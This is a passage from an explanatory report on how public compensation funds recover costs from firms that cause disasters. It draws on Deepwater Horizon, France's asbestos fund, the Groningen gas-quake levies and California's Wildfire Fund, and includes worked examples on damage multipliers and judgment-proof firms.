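This is partly because the limit covered only some of BP's costs. BP spent more than $14 billion on the response and cleanup, which the Act does not cap for offshore wells. Fines were also outside the limit. In 2012, BP agreed to pay $4 billion to settle criminal charges. Its $20.8 billion civil settlement with the federal government and the Gulf states, which a court approved in 2016, included a $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty.

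BP would also probably have lost its liability limit if anyone had challenged it, because a single relevant breach of a safety rule was enough to remove the limit. In June 2010, after meeting President Obama, the company agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. That October it formally waived the limit in court while denying gross negligence. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent.

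BP also had commercial reasons to pay. It held many drilling leases in American waters and sold fuel to the US government, which later suspended it from new federal contracts for more than a year. A company with no future business in the country would have had less to lose by fighting every claim.

The trust fund supplied emergency money for the government's own response and billed BP for it, but it could not have replaced BP as the source of compensation because it could spend at most $1 billion on a single spill. The Government Accountability Office warned that this limit applied to total spending, so BP's repayments did not free up more money for the same spill.

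Deepwater Horizon is good evidence that a government can make a rich company pay for a disaster when the cause is obvious and the company wants to stay in business. It is weaker evidence of the fund's power to recover money from the company, because BP paid most victims directly, under exceptional political pressure.

### France's asbestos fund

France banned asbestos from 1997 and created a compensation fund, FIVA, under a law of December 2000. The fund covers people who became ill after exposure to asbestos in France, whether at work or elsewhere, and their families. It compensates them in full, including for pain and lost enjoyment of life, but deducts what social security and others have already paid for the same harm. Anyone who accepts its offer gives up the right to sue over that harm, and the fund takes over the claim against the employer.

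This is subrogation, so the fund has to prove what the victim would have had to prove. French workers' compensation normally pays fixed benefits regardless of fault and protects the employer from further claims. An employer owes more only for an "inexcusable fault". In a group of asbestos cases in February 2002, France's highest civil court made such a fault easier to prove. It held that an employer commits one if it knew or should have known of the danger and did not take the necessary steps to protect its workers.

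FIVA has typically paid out a few hundred million euros a year and recovered a few tens of millions, which suggests a recovery rate of roughly a tenth. The rate for any single year is imprecise because the fund usually recovers money some years after it pays the victims.

Several features of asbestos cases help explain the gap. Asbestos cancers often appear 20 to 40 years after exposure, by which time the employer may have closed and the records may be gone. A shipyard worker may have handled asbestos for four employers, none of which can be shown to have caused the tumour. Some victims were self-employed or breathed in fibres at home, so they have no employer to sue. In 2004 France's highest administrative court also held the state liable for failing to protect workers from asbestos, so taxpayers would bear some of the cost even if the fund pursued every claim successfully.

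The fund also has little reason to pursue small claims. Many of its claimants have thickened or scarred tissue around the lungs but no cancer, and their awards can be too small to justify years of litigation. A budget report published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, sets a goal of making and paying FIVA's offers faster, but the budget programme has no goal for recoveries.

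Individual employers pay even less than the tenth that FIVA recovers. When FIVA wins a case, the local health insurance office generally pays FIVA and then has to collect from the employer. If the employer no longer exists, the cost stays with the workers' compensation system, which all employers finance. For years, an employer could also avoid repaying the office if the office had made mistakes in handling the original claim. A change in the law ended this for cases begun from 2013.

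A charge today cannot change what factories did in the 1970s, but it can influence firms that now expose their workers to other slow-acting hazards. If those firms expect the same treatment, they will expect to pay about a tenth of the additional compensation, perhaps 30 years later, under different managers.

### Groningen's earthquakes

The Groningen field was one of the largest gas fields in Europe. Extraction set off hundreds of small earthquakes, which cracked walls and reduced the value of homes across the region. The operator, NAM, is a joint venture between Shell and ExxonMobil. Production stopped in October 2023.

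Dutch law makes a mine operator strictly liable for damage from ground movement. Since the end of 2016 it has also presumed that gas extraction caused any damage in the area that looks like earthquake damage, unless the operator shows another cause. At first residents had to claim from NAM. A public commission took over in 2018, and the Institute for Mining Damage Groningen (IMG) replaced it in July 2020. IMG pays residents, and the government charges NAM for the cost. The government also pays to strengthen buildings that might not survive a larger earthquake.

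How much NAM pays depends heavily on the legal form of the bill. Until July 2023 the state invoiced NAM, under an agreement with the company, for the cost of strengthening buildings. According to the Dutch government's letter to parliament *Juridische procedures NAM, Shell en ExxonMobil* (2025), NAM paid only 60% of these invoices from the third quarter of 2020, and 30% for the first half of 2023. More than €550 million, before interest, was still unpaid in September 2025.

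The government now recovers the same kind of cost through a statutory levy. In November 2025 it charged NAM €1.35 billion for damage and strengthening costs from 2024. The Dutch government's *Herstel Groningen* (2026) reports that NAM objected but paid in full six weeks later. NAM, Shell and ExxonMobil had asked a court to suspend payment, but the court refused, partly because NAM did not dispute that it could pay. A Belgian ExxonMobil company had also asked an international tribunal to suspend the levies or order 30% of the money into escrow. The tribunal refused both requests in late December.

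NAM therefore withheld much of what it owed by contract but paid the levy in full. It can withhold disputed invoice amounts until the state wins the dispute, but it has to pay the levy first and win a dispute to get the money back. Even so, the state did not charge NAM the levy until a year or more after spending the money.

NAM's objections are mainly about how generously IMG compensates people. The law allows the state to charge NAM only for compensation that fits within ordinary liability law, so anything IMG pays beyond that stays with taxpayers. In June 2026 a court issued the first full rulings on the levies, described in the Dutch government's *Gaswinning* (2026):

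- The court upheld charges of about €268 million for physical damage in the second half of 2020. NAM had argued, among other things, that IMG presumed earthquakes were the cause of damage across too wide an area.
- It partly annulled charges of about €494 million for the fall in home values. The government could charge NAM for homes that owners had sold or rented out. For unsold homes, however, IMG had calculated the loss as of 1 January 2019, when the fall in prices was not yet stable enough. The minister must decide again on that part of the charge.

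If the minister can't justify the charge for unsold homes, the state will bear the cost. Residents keep their awards either way. Drimble's *Miljoenenstrijd Staat en NAM krijgt vervolg* (2026) reported in July that both sides were appealing.

Older costs are in arbitration. NAM began two cases in early 2022, one over strengthening and one over damage payments from 2018 to mid-2020. It had paid the damage invoices in full but disputed part of them and demanded more information. In January 2026 the Dutch government expected a first award on strengthening by the end of March and one on damage by 1 July, both later than planned. When members of the Dutch lower house asked that spring whether the state could lose hundreds of millions of euros or billions, the minister declined to predict the awards. The first awards will decide whether the state charged the right costs and gave NAM enough information,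 and a later phase may be needed to set the amounts.

Shell and ExxonMobil have brought a third case about their 2018 agreement with the state, which covers the end of gas production and who pays for the damage. The first award is not due before 2028. According to a 2025 letter from the Dutch government, the tribunal in that case ordered the state to provide information on earlier damage claims for each building that had received compensation. A fund that wants its money back therefore needs records that satisfy the firm's auditors as well as its own. Companies in the Shell and ExxonMobil groups have also started claims against the Netherlands under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Shell wants full compensation for its alleged losses, so if it wins, it could recover money that the levies took from NAM.

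NAM may also have less money by the time these cases end. In 2018 Shell and ExxonMobil gave the state unlimited guarantees for NAM's obligations on damage and strengthening, and promised suitable security for the period after the guarantees expire. They had not provided that security by September 2025. NAM's accounts for 2024 showed a €3 billion dividend to the two companies. Nieuws.nl's *NAM keert €1,43 miljard uit, minister bezorgd* (2026) reported in October that NAM was paying them another €1.43 billion. The payment took NAM's equity below 25% of its total assets, the minimum the companies had agreed with the state. NAM can reclaim the money until September 2031 and says this keeps it robust. The opinion site Joop's *Shell en ExxonMobil plunderen NAM-kas waaruit compensatie moet komen voor slachtoffers aardbevingsschade* cites a warning from Herman Bröring, a professor of public administration,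 that taxpayers may end up paying for the damage.

NAM's payments also overstate what Shell and ExxonMobil lose. The Dutch state shares in the field's costs through a state-owned partner company and lower tax receipts. Its share is usually put at about 73%, which would leave the two companies with roughly €365 million of the €1.35 billion levy. This need not make them careless, because the state took a similar share of the profits, and a firm that keeps 27% of the gains and bears 27% of the harm weighs the two correctly. But the state also decided how much gas NAM could extract. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the state and the oil companies had put gas revenue ahead of the safety of Groningen's residents.

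### What low recovery does to care

In the earlier example, a firm worth $20 billion can spend $60 million a year to cut its yearly risk of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If the fund always recovers its money, this precaution saves the firm an average of $100 million a year. If the firm expects the fund to recover only 30%, an accident costs it $3 billion on average, and the precaution saves it only $30 million a year. That is less than the $60 million the precaution costs, so the firm does better by accepting the higher risk.

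Dividing the charge by the chance of recovery can restore the incentive. If an accident does $10 billion of harm and the fund has a 30% chance of recovering anything, it should charge $10 billion divided by 0.3, or about $33 billion, when it succeeds. The firm then expects to pay $10 billion per accident, as it would if the fund always recovered exactly the harm. Lawyers and economists call the charge divided by the harm, here about 3.3, a damage multiplier.

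| Chance of recovery | Firm's yearly saving if the charge is $10 billion | Does it take the $60 million precaution? | Charge that restores the full $100 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | Yes | $10 billion |
| 75% | $75 million | Yes | $13.3 billion |
| 50% | $50 million | No | $20 billion |
| 30% | $30 million | No | $33.3 billion |
| 10% | $10 million | No | $100 billion |

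A firm worth $20 billion can pay at most $20 billion of the $33 billion, so with a 30% chance of recovery it expects to pay $6 billion per accident. The precaution then saves the firm $60 million a year, exactly what it costs, so the firm has no financial reason to take it. The firm would refuse a precaution that had the same benefit but cost $70 million, even though society would gain $30 million from it. If the accident also destroyed part of the firm's value, there would be less left to recover, and the firm would refuse the $60 million precaution too.

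A multiplier can fully correct the incentive only if the chance of recovery is at least the harm divided by the firm's wealth. For this firm, the minimum is 50%. For an accident that does $1 billion of harm, it would be 5%, so multipliers are much more useful for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.

When liability depends on fault, the firm takes the precaution at any recovery rate above 30%. A rate of 10%, like FIVA's, would still be much too low.

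Delay has a similar effect if the firm doesn't have to pay interest. At a discount rate of 7%, a $10 billion charge due ten years after an accident has a present value of about $5.1 billion when the accident happens. The precaution then saves the firm only $51 million a year, so the firm skips it even though the fund will eventually recover every dollar. Charging interest at the firm's discount rate removes the problem. A lower fixed statutory rate gives the firm a reason to prolong the dispute.

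### When nobody knows who did it

A multiplier suits cases in which the fund often can't identify the injurer. A ship that discharges oil at night may leave a slick that nobody can trace. If investigators trace one such ship in three, charging it three times the harm means that captains can expect to pay, on average, for the damage they cause.

The case for a multiplier is much weaker when everyone knows who caused the accident. Polinsky and Shavell made this point in *Punitive Damages* (1998), using the Exxon Valdez as an example. Exxon had no realistic chance of escaping responsibility for the spill, so a charge equal to the harm was enough for deterrence, and a higher one could make shipping oil too expensive. American courts have also limited multipliers for their own reasons. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages in maritime cases of this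 kind should not exceed compensatory damages, and it reduced the punitive damages for the same spill from $2.5 billion to about $508 million to match the compensatory award.

A multiplier also gives firms a stronger reason to avoid detection. A captain who faces damages of three times the harm is more likely to switch off a tracking device or falsify a log. Better detection avoids this problem. The Coast Guard, for example, has a laboratory that compares spilled oil with samples from the tanks of suspected ships.

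In asbestos cases, the difficulty is often choosing among several known employers. A court could divide the charge among them by how much exposure each caused, much as Rosenberg would use statistics to set a charge when nobody can tell which cancers a plant caused. This would recover more of the money without making any employer pay the others' shares.

### When nobody pursues the firm

A fund can also recover little because it sues too rarely, settles for too little or keeps poor records. A multiplier is a bad remedy for this. By Choi and Sanchirico's argument, a firm facing $33 billion will spend far more on its defence than one facing $10 billion, so a fund that struggled to win the smaller case may be even less likely to win the larger one. If the fund settles every claim for a fixed sum that its managers consider respectable, multiplying the nominal charge doesn't change what the firm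 pays.

An average recovery rate can also hide large differences between firms. Suppose a fund always collects from foreign companies and never from a national champion. If the foreign companies cause half of the accidents and the national champion causes the other half, the recovery rate is 50%. Doubling the charge to offset this would make the foreign companies pay twice the harm they do and still give the national champion no reason to be careful. The correct multiplier depends on each firm's chance of paying, and no multiplier can help when that chance is zero.

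Pursuing the firm properly is usually better. In the running example, raising the recovery rate from 30% to just above 60% would persuade the firm to take the precaution, for a net gain to society of $40 million a year. Accidents would then happen once in 100 years on average, so it would be worth spending up to $4 billion more on lawyers and investigators after each one. A fund that judges a lawsuit only by the money it brings in will spend too little, because it ignores the accidents that firms prevent when they expect to pay.

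## How has California's wildfire fund charged utilities for the fires they cause?

California's Wildfire Fund covers most of the damage from very large fires started by the equipment of the state's three big private electricity companies. A company must repay the fund, up to a cap, only if it acted unreasonably. In more than seven years, no company has repaid any money. The first case to test the rule, over two fires started by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reached a proposed decision in November 2026.

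### Strict liability and a bankruptcy

California's constitution requires compensation when the government takes or damages private property for public use. Courts also apply this rule to private utilities under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, so a utility is strictly liable for property damage if its power line starts a fire. The usual justification is that everyone who uses electricity should share the cost of the damage caused by supplying it.

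A city-owned utility can spread the cost of fire claims among its customers by raising its prices. A private utility can pass on only the costs that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) considers reasonable. San Diego Gas & Electric paid claims for several 2007 fires and asked to recover $379 million from its customers. In 2017 the commission refused because it found that the company had managed its equipment imprudently. Investors saw that a utility could owe billions of dollars without being at fault, and that its shareholders might have to pay all of it.

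Destructive fires followed in 2017 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It faced an estimated $18.4 billion in claims from those two years, according to Greentech Media's *California Assembly Passes $21B Wildfire Fund for Utilities* (2019). The California Senate's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, lists the San Diego decision and the bankruptcy among the reasons legislators created the fund. The California Legislature's *AB 1054* (2019), which the governor signed that July, established it.

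### Who finances the fund

The law aimed to give the fund about $21 billion to pay claims, half from the utilities' shareholders and half from their customers. Customers pay about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. The shareholders' half is $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year for ten years, according to the law firm Milbank's *AB 1054 Utility Wildfire Funds*. Each company's share depends mainly on how much of its territory and how many of its power lines are in areas of high fire danger. One analyst put PG&E's share at roughly 64%.

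Shareholders pay these contributions, but the amount doesn't rise when a company causes a fire. The contributions therefore work like the flat-rate premiums of the US nuclear and terrorism programmes, and any extra incentive to be careful has to come from the clawback.

### How a claim moves through the fund

1. The fire must qualify. Either the responsible agency or a court finds that a participating utility's equipment caused it, or the utility settles a claim that says so and a court approves the dismissal of the case.
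2. The utility settles with the victims and pays the first $1 billion of claims in a calendar year. If the law requires it to carry more than $1 billion of insurance, the threshold is that higher amount.
3. The fund reviews the settlements and reimburses the utility for claims above the threshold. This review matters because a utility that is settling claims with the fund's money has less reason to bargain hard.
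4. The utility asks the commission to review its costs, including those that the fund has paid. The commission considers whether the company did what a reasonable utility would have done in the same circumstances. It can approve all or part of the costs, and it can take account of things outside the company's control that made the damage worse, such as wind.
5. If the commission disallows any of the costs that the fund paid, the utility must reimburse the fund within six months, up to the cap.

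The cap is 20% of what the law calls the utility's transmission and distribution equity rate base. The rate base is the value of the assets on which regulators let a utility earn a return, and the equity part is the share that shareholders financed. If a utility has $40 billion of power lines and related equipment and shareholders financed half, the cap is $4 billion. Some summaries omit the word "equity", including one in the minutes published by the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund. In this example, that omission would double the cap to $8 billion.

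*Section 3292*, as reproduced by LegalFix, sets the repayment at the disallowed costs or the cap, whichever is lower. It also subtracts what the utility has already repaid within a three-year period, so a company that has just repaid $4 billion for one fire might owe nothing for a second.

According to the California Wildfire Fund's *Participating Utility Companies*, the cap doesn't apply if the utility had no valid safety certificate when the fire began, or if the fund's administrator finds that the utility acted with "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others".

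The certificate also affects the burden of proof in the commission's review. Normally a utility has to prove that it acted reasonably. A utility with a certificate is presumed to have done so unless opponents raise what the law calls a "serious doubt" about its conduct. If they do, the utility has to prove its case as usual.

The table shows what happens after a fire that does $11 billion of damage, if the utility's cap is $4 billion and the commission disallows either all of the costs or none of them.

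| | Reasonable conduct | Unreasonable conduct, cap applies | Unreasonable conduct, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total claims | $11 billion | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Fund's payment above the threshold | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Utility's repayment | Nothing | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Fund's recovery rate | 0% | 40% | 100% |

### The Kincade and Dixie fires

The Kincade Fire began in Sonoma County in October 2019, burned 77,000 acres, and destroyed 374 structures, including wineries. The Dixie Fire began in July 2021, when a tree fell on a PG&E distribution line in the northern Sierra Nevada. It burned nearly a million acres, the second-largest fire in California's history. PG&E estimates total claims at $1.325 billion for Kincade and $2.125 billion for Dixie, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council.

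The fund pays at most 40% of the eligible claims for Kincade, because that fire began while PG&E was in bankruptcy. On these estimates, it would pay about $130 million for Kincade and $1.125 billion for Dixie, or roughly $1.26 billion in all. By the end of September 2025 it had paid $674 million.

PG&E applied for the commission's review on 14 November 2025. This was the first case to use the new presumption, according to PG&E's *2025 Dixie Kincade FAQs* (2025). The company asked to keep the fund's money and to charge its customers $1.59 billion for claims and related costs that the fund doesn't cover, plus $314 million for emergency response and repairs.

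The commission had to judge whether PG&E should have prevented the Dixie fire and whether something outside the company's control made it worse. State fire investigators had criticised PG&E's slow response to an outage on the line that day. PG&E argued that air crews had nearly contained the fire when an unidentified drone forced them to land (Maxwell, 2026, *PG&E Blames Rogue Drone for Escalating Dixie Fire*). If the commission accepts that argument, it can let PG&E recover part of its costs even if the company's conduct was poor.

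The proposed decision came on 13 November 2026. The CPUC's *New Filings* (2026) describes it in one sentence, as authorising PG&E to recover costs of the two fires from its customers, and gives neither an amount nor a finding on prudence. But the commission can authorise recovery only of just and reasonable costs, and whether costs meet that standard depends mainly on how the utility behaved. The proposal therefore implies that PG&E acted reasonably, at least for the costs it would allow.

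Only the same fault test determines how much of the fund's money PG&E must repay, because the full $1.26 billion is below its cap of several billion dollars. If the commission approves all the costs the fund covered, PG&E will repay nothing, and the fund will have recovered nothing for its first two fires. If the commission disallows all of them, PG&E will owe the full amount.

The commission had not had time to adopt the proposal by early December, because California law normally requires it to wait at least 30 days before a vote. The commissioners can also change or reject the proposal.

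PG&E has also paid penalties for both fires. The commission fined it $125 million over Kincade, according to Power Technology. The penalty for Dixie was $45 million, which the company said it would not pass on to customers (Claims Journal, *California Utilities Regulator Okays $45 Million Penalty for PG&E*, 2024). Of that, $40 million was for converting the company's records to electronic form, which benefits PG&E itself. Together the two penalties come to about 5% of the estimated claims.

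Shareholders could lose much more from a fire before the fund existed. Southern California Edison sought to recover $5.6 billion in claims and legal costs from the 2018 Woolsey Fire. Energy Central's *Preview of the California Public Utilities Commission's December 18, 2025 Voting Meeting* (2025) describes a settlement that would let Edison recover only 35%, leaving the company to bear about $3.7 billion. The facts of the fires differ, so the gap between the two outcomes can't all be due to the new law, but Edison had to seek recovery without the presumption that now helps PG&E.

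### The Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire, which started above the Los Angeles suburb of Altadena on 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed 9,400 structures. Investigators suspected an Edison transmission line. In September, Edison reported that it had settled one claim and that a court had approved the dismissal. This made the fire eligible for the fund without an official finding on its cause.

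The damage runs to tens of billions of dollars, and the fund expected to have about $21 billion available to cover it. At the end of 2025 it held a little over $14 billion in cash and investments. The rest of the $21 billion would have to come from future contributions and borrowing.

Edison opened a direct payment programme that let survivors claim online, with or without a lawyer, and Edison promised a decision within 90 days. Anyone who accepts an offer gives up the right to sue Edison over the fire. By 4 February 2026, the programme had received 2,120 claims and made 320 offers worth $137.9 million, an average of about $430,000, but had made only 36 payments. Many more survivors have sued. The California Senate paper reports about 1,500 pending lawsuits with 20,000 individual plaintiffs.

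The fund does not pay survivors directly, so how soon they are compensated depends on how quickly Edison settles. To encourage early settlements, the fund was negotiating an agreement to give Edison the money when a settlement was ready for payment. Edison would otherwise have to borrow it first, which would cost customers $20 million to $40 million a year.

Home insurers are also claiming money from Edison by subrogation. One insurer settled for 52 cents per dollar it had paid or would pay its customers, more than the 40 cents recommended in AB 1054. For every $1 billion that insurers pay to homeowners, the difference costs the fund $120 million.

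Insurers sometimes sell these claims at a discount to hedge funds, which then try to collect more from the utility. The concern that this makes settlements more expensive has come up in discussions at the fund's oversight council. The sale doesn't affect the homeowner, because the insurer has already paid them.

Edison has sued Los Angeles County, several of its agencies, the city of Pasadena and local water companies. It says their negligence caused a significant part of the damage and wants them to share the cost. If Edison wins, local taxpayers will pay some of it.

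### The 2025 law and the April 2026 study

Legislators passed SB 254 because the fund might run out, and the governor signed it on 19 September 2025. The law created a second account for later fires, with up to $9 billion from customers and $9 billion from shareholders, and extended the customers' charge to 2045. The original fund will still pay for the Eaton fire.

The new account has a similar clawback. Under *Public Utilities Code section 3299.10* (Public.Law), the cap is again 20% of the equity rate base, now measured in the year the fire started. SB 254 also gives a utility 30 days to buy an insurer's claim on the terms a hedge fund has offered. According to the California Senate paper, utilities are unlikely to use this right, and it is unlikely to save much.

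The law also ordered a study of what should come next. The California Earthquake Authority, which administers the fund, published *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* in April 2026. The more radical of its options for the legislature would end strict liability for fires that utilities cause, abolish insurers' right of subrogation, or create a state backstop for utilities' liability. Another would set up a "fast pay" scheme for survivors.

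Ending strict liability would have a limited effect on shareholders' incentives, because a utility that behaved reasonably can already pass its costs to customers and keep the fund's money. It would mainly change who pays for fires that happen anyway. Electricity customers would stop paying, and homeowners would have to rely on their own insurance or bear the loss. The reform would also make it harder to hold a careless utility liable, because victims would have to prove negligence in court.

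Abolishing subrogation would weaken deterrence more directly. Suppose a careless utility burns down an insured house worth $1 million. The homeowner is paid either way, but if the insurer can't claim against the utility, the utility owes nothing for the insured part of the loss. Home insurance would also cost more, since insurers now recover some of this money. The fund would last longer, but partly because another group of households would be covering losses it now pays for.

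### Utilities, customers and survivors

Utilities want the state to limit or spread their liability. They argue that investors will lend at lower interest rates to a company that can't lose everything in one fire, and that customers benefit from the savings. In August 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked legislators to limit what utilities pay to victims and lawyers (Austin, 2026, *Newsom returns to a defining California fight*). The session ended without a deal.

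PG&E then postponed about $2 billion of investment, according to *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse* (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026). In October its chief executive, Patti Poppe, warned that inaction would "continue to get increasingly expensive for our customers" (quoted in DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*). Her warning has some support, since the rating agency Fitch had downgraded its outlook for PG&E the month before, citing the lack of progress on liability. But PG&E wants lower liability, which gives it a reason to blame its spending cuts on the lack of reform.

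The commission shares some of the utilities' concerns. Its *SB 254 Study Information and Recommendations* (2026) calls the present burden on utilities and their customers "outsized and unsustainable". A summary by the California State Association of Counties, *CPUC Releases Report on Wildfire Liability and Cost Recommendations* (2026), says the commission suggested changing strict liability, capping some damages, and possibly making local governments contribute to a fund.

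Between 2019 and 2024, the commission authorised utilities to charge customers about $40 billion through electricity prices for wildfire prevention and liability. In 2024 these costs made up 27% of PG&E's revenue from customers. Critics object that customers have to pay even when a company's equipment has caused a disaster. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, made this complaint in *California grants 'safety' certificate to PG&E* (2022), after the state renewed the company's certificate within months of the Dixie Fire.

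Survivors have less to gain from an argument between shareholders and customers. They care about whether they will be paid in full and how long it will take. Survivors of the Eaton Fire pressed Edison for emergency housing money while they waited for settlements. Victims of the earlier PG&E fires had to claim from a bankruptcy trust that never had enough to pay them in full. In November 2026, the Utility Fire Alliance petitioned the commission to develop a path to full restitution for fire victims. A limit on damages would save customers and shareholders money at the survivors' expense.

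### Does the clawback make utilities careful?

For most fires, the cap is too high to limit what a company repays. A company with a $4 billion cap would have to repay everything the fund spent on a fire that did up to $5 billion of damage, if the commission disallowed all the costs. The Kincade and Dixie fires each did well under $5 billion of damage.

Edison's repayments to the fund are capped at about $4 billion, so even if the commission finds that Edison acted unreasonably in the Eaton fire, the fund can recover only about a fifth of the $21 billion it might pay out. Edison could owe roughly as much for Eaton as it is set to lose over Woolsey, a much less costly fire.

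Suppose better maintenance would cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion fire from 2% to 1%, and a utility that does it would always pass the fault test. The maintenance is worth up to $200 million a year to society. If the commission always catches a utility that skips it, the utility faces a 2% chance each year of repaying $4 billion, so it would spend up to $80 million a year to avoid that risk. If the commission catches it only half the time, that amount falls to $40 million. Shareholders paying for the maintenance themselves would therefore refuse some precautions that are well worth their cost to society.

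Customers, rather than shareholders, pay for most precautions. When the commission approves the cost of trimming trees or insulating wires, the utility adds it to their bills. Utilities usually also earn a profit on capital investment, such as new lines. This gives them much less reason to skimp on safety, and may even lead them to choose an expensive project over a cheaper one that works as well. Legislators tried to limit this in 2019 by denying shareholders a return on $5 billion of wildfire investment, and in 2025 they did the same for another $6 billion. The commission thinks the present system doesn't reduce fire risk cost-effectively.

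The clawback therefore matters most for care that a budget can't guarantee. Regulators can approve money for inspections, but managers still decide whether to send someone promptly to a faulty line or to remove an old one that nobody uses. The commission would examine these same decisions after a fire.

The commission's review comes very late. The proposed decision on Kincade came seven years after the fire, and Poppe joined PG&E more than a year after the fire started. Managers who expect to have left before the commission rules may care more about a fire's immediate consequences, some of which are severe. The share price of Edison's parent company fell by more than a quarter in the week after the Eaton Fire began. Investors evidently didn't think the fund and the cap would protect them completely, although some may have feared that the fund would run out.

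### What safety certificates and inspections add

A state office reviews each utility's fire prevention plan and issues certificates that last 12 months. To get one, a utility must have an approved plan and act on an assessment of its safety culture, among other requirements. The office also examines whether executives' pay depends enough on safety, and has found that not every utility meets this standard.

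This system has an important advantage over the clawback because it applies before a fire. An inspector who finds a tree leaning towards a line can have it removed, without waiting for a disaster and then proving who was at fault. A company that lost its certificate would also lose the presumption of reasonable conduct and the cap, so after a fire like Eaton it could owe the fund $21 billion instead of $4 billion.

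The threat works only if the office is willing to refuse certificates, and all three large utilities have one. When the office certified PG&E after Dixie, it acknowledged that the company had "additional work to complete". Refusing would have been hard to justify to the public, partly because PG&E supplies millions of people and would have faced unlimited repayment for the next fire. An all-or-nothing certificate is difficult to use against a company that is neither very safe nor very dangerous. A cap that rose as a utility's safety record worsened would let regulators charge for poor performance without threatening the company's survival.

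The certificate can also weaken the later charge. It shows that a company had an adequate plan and the right procedures, but a fire usually starts at one place, where somebody may not have followed them. The company still starts the commission's review with the presumption in its favour. Inspection reports could help correct this, because if inspectors recorded a defect that the utility then failed to repair, opponents would have good evidence for a serious doubt.

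## What happens when the harm exceeds what the firm owns?

If an accident does more harm than a firm's assets and insurance can cover, the firm is judgment-proof, and even a fund with a perfect right of recourse recovers only part of what it paid. The firm also has too little reason to prevent the accident, because it loses everything whether the harm slightly or vastly exceeds what it owns. Public funds ran into this problem in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident and in the American coal industry.

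### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the standard analysis. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, exactly as if the harm had been $30,000. In the notation of the basic accident model, an injurer with assets of w chooses its spending on care, c, to minimise

c + p(c) × min(h, w)

where min(h, w) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm exceeds the assets, any further harm makes no difference to the injurer's choice.

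Suppose a firm has assets of $20 billion, no debts and no insurance. Each year it has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and it can cut that chance to 1% by spending $500 million a year. The precaution prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, so society gains a net $500 million a year from it. But the firm can lose at most $20 billion in an accident, so the precaution saves it at most $200 million a year, and it declines to spend the $500 million. Under strict liability, the firm would need assets of at least $50 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

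Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a careful firm escapes liability altogether. A careless firm in the example expects to lose 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million a year. It still would not buy the $500 million precaution, but it would buy one costing $300 million, which it would refuse under strict liability. The firm would need $25 billion in assets before it bought the $500 million precaution, down from $50 billion under strict liability.

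Shavell's comparison assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) takes up this assumption. If care costs money, a firm that loses everything in an accident has less left to compensate victims because of what it spent on safety, so the victims in effect pay for part of the precaution. This matters little when accidents are rare. The firm in the example would have lost the $500 million anyway in one year out of 100, which reduces the real cost of the precaution to $495 million.

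Limited assets also encourage firms to enter businesses they should stay out of. Suppose the firm's activity earns $1 billion a year before accident costs. It does $2 billion of expected harm without the precaution, which costs $500 million and reduces that harm to $1 billion. Society would be better off without the activity in either case. But a firm that skips the precaution expects to lose only $400 million a year, so it still expects a profit of $600 million.

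Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost the careless firm at least $2 billion a year, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses it would never have borne. Logue (1994), in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, notes that insurance can help both victims and deterrence if premiums reflect a firm's record or its safety features, but that almost all policies have limits. In Shavell's model, a firm forced to buy full cover takes the right amount of care if its insurer can observe that care, but none if the insurer can't.

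A legislature could instead admit only firms with enough assets to pay for an accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this keeps out some firms that ought to operate. A firm that could easily pay $1 billion a year for the harm it is expected to do might never have the $100 billion in assets it would need to qualify. Safety rules and criminal penalties don't have this drawback, and they can influence managers however few assets the firm has. But a regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a firm that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the accidents that remain.

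### What the fund changes, and what it leaves alone

If a public fund pays every victim in full and has an unlimited right of recourse against the firm, it pays out $100 billion after the accident and takes the firm's $20 billion. Without the fund, the victims would have shared that $20 billion. The firm loses the same amount either way, so the precaution still saves it only $200 million a year, and the firm still declines to take it.

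The fund moves the remaining $80 billion of loss from the victims to taxpayers. With or without the fund, the careless firm receives a subsidy of $1.6 billion a year, which is 2% of the $80 billion. Before the fund existed, the people living near its plant provided this subsidy without agreeing to it. The good case for spreading the loss across the whole population rests on compensation and fairness, not deterrence.

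This also means abolishing the fund would not make the firm careful. Anyone who opposes full compensation because it encourages recklessness has to explain how a larger award changes the firm's behaviour when the firm would lose everything anyway. The plausible answers all involve other people who would have pressed the firm to be safe.

Lenders are one such group. Suppose they supplied $8 billion of the firm's $20 billion and would rank behind the victims after an accident. They would lose their $8 billion, and shareholders would lose the other $12 billion. If lenders can see whether the firm has taken the precaution, they should charge a careful firm about $80 million a year less in interest. Adding the $120 million that shareholders save directly gives the full $200 million. If the government also rescues the lenders so that the firm can keep operating, that difference in interest disappears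 and the precaution is worth only $120 million to the firm. Paying the victims does not have this effect, but governments may find it convenient to arrange the payment and the rescue together.

Customers may also scrutinize a firm's safety less if a fund covers their losses. Without the fund, a company that could lose its own business in a supplier's accident might insist on inspecting the supplier first. This pressure was probably never strong where the victims had no dealings with the firm.

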